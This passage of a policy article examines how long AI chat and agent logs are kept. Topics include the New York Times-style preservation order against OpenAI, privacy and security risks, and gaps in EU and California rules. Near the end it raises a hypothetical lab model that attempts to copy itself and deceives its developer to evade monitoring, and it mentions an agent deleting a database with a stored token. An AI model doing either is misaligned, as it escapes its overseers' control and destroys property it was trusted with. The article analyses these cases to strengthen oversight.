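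The order applied to millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A user who tried to intervene compared it to mass surveillance. Wang rejected the comparison because the order required OpenAI to store the chats, not to publish them or give them to the government. But a user who has deleted a conversation about an illness may reasonably object to OpenAI storing it, even privately.

The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving chats from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

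By then the two sides were arguing about older logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones, because more than 99.99% of the sample's chats had nothing to do with the case. In November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

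OpenAI's percentage is less persuasive than it sounds, because 0.01% of 20 million is still 2,000 conversations. The irrelevant chats are also useful, because an expert measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces articles has to count the conversations in which it doesn't. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in 100,000, the full sample would contain about 200 examples, while a sample of 20,000 would probably contain none.

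Even the full sample could not test the suspicion that led to the first order, because it covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024, and most chats from that period that users had deleted were gone before the preservation order began.

The publishers needed a large sample to estimate how often something happened. The firm in the payments case wants to know what happened in one session, so a judge could protect its claim by ordering that the agent's log for that night be kept.

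### The case against keeping everything

The privacy objection applies to any law that requires long retention. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal problems, and an agent's log can contain emails from people who never agreed to deal with an AI system. Once a log exists, the police or an opposing lawyer may request it for reasons unrelated to any AI incident. Removing names helps, but details such as an unusual job or illness can still identify someone.

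Long retention is also a security risk. A thief could steal about six times as much from an operator that keeps its logs for six months as from one that keeps them for 30 days. Agents' logs can be especially dangerous because they may contain passwords and access tokens, like the token the PocketOS agent used to delete a database.

The price of storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. If an operator runs 10,000 sessions a day and each produces 4 megabytes of text, six months of logs would take up about 7,300 gigabytes. Storing them at 2 cents per gigabyte would cost about $146 a month. Screen recordings would cost far more. For a small company, the larger expense is likely to be the staff who protect the logs, answer requests for them and remove personal data.

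The main reply is to keep logs briefly and extend the period after an incident. If the same operator kept every session for 30 days and ten suspicious sessions from each day for two years, it would have about 307,000 sessions in storage at any time, compared with 1.8 million if it kept everything for six months. But someone has to notice the incident within 30 days, and neither the firm nor the Philadelphia police did.

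One possible way around this comes from aviation, where rules have for decades required more hours of measurements than of the crew's conversation. An operator could delete the full text after 30 days but keep a short record of each action for two years, showing the time, the model version, the tool and the account paid. It could also keep the seals, so that if the firm later found its own copy of the deleted transcript, they would show whether anyone had changed it. The short record would prove that the agent sent the $400,000, but probably not why.

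Storing logs with outside companies can limit both snooping and tampering. The operator could encrypt each log and store it with one independent company while another holds the key. A thief who broke into only one of the companies would get nothing readable, and the operator could not delete the log after a complaint. A court could still order both companies to cooperate, so users would have to trust judges to keep such orders narrow.

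*Why Most AI Incidents Are Evidence Failures, Not Model Failures* argues that many incidents escalate because institutions cannot reconstruct what an AI system told people. That is a good reason to keep records of the AI outputs people relied on. But the article expressly doesn't assess what caused the incidents, so it can't support its title's claim about "most" incidents or show that more logging would have prevented any harm.

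### What would still go unrecorded

Europe's logging rules would probably not cover the payments agent even after 2027, because paying a company's suppliers is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III. The operator could continue deleting its logs after 30 days or keep none.

The Act leaves another gap when people download a model and run it on their own computers, because the developer never receives the logs and so has none under its control. Someone who uses the model privately isn't a deployer under the Act and has no duty to keep the logs. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, according to ETO AGORA's copy of the text.

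Near misses would mostly go unreported as well, because the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm. If a bank's fraud filter had stopped the $400,000 payment, there would have been no loss to report, even though the agent would have made the same mistake. Wei and Heim count such events as incidents because they can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt.

The rules cover little internal use before release, as the laboratory case shows. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. SB 53 does cover a developer's internal use, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft or unauthorised copying of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside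 a test designed to provoke it. The laboratory could therefore say that the model's attempt to copy itself hurt nobody and took place in such a test, and it might then have no duty to report the attempt or keep the log.

A legislator could narrow this gap by requiring a laboratory's software to send the latest seal of its log to an outside body every few minutes during internal tests. The seals would disclose nothing about the model or the laboratory's research, but they would prove that a log existed at the time. If the laboratory were later accused, it could not claim that no record had been made, and a refusal to produce the record would be much harder to explain.
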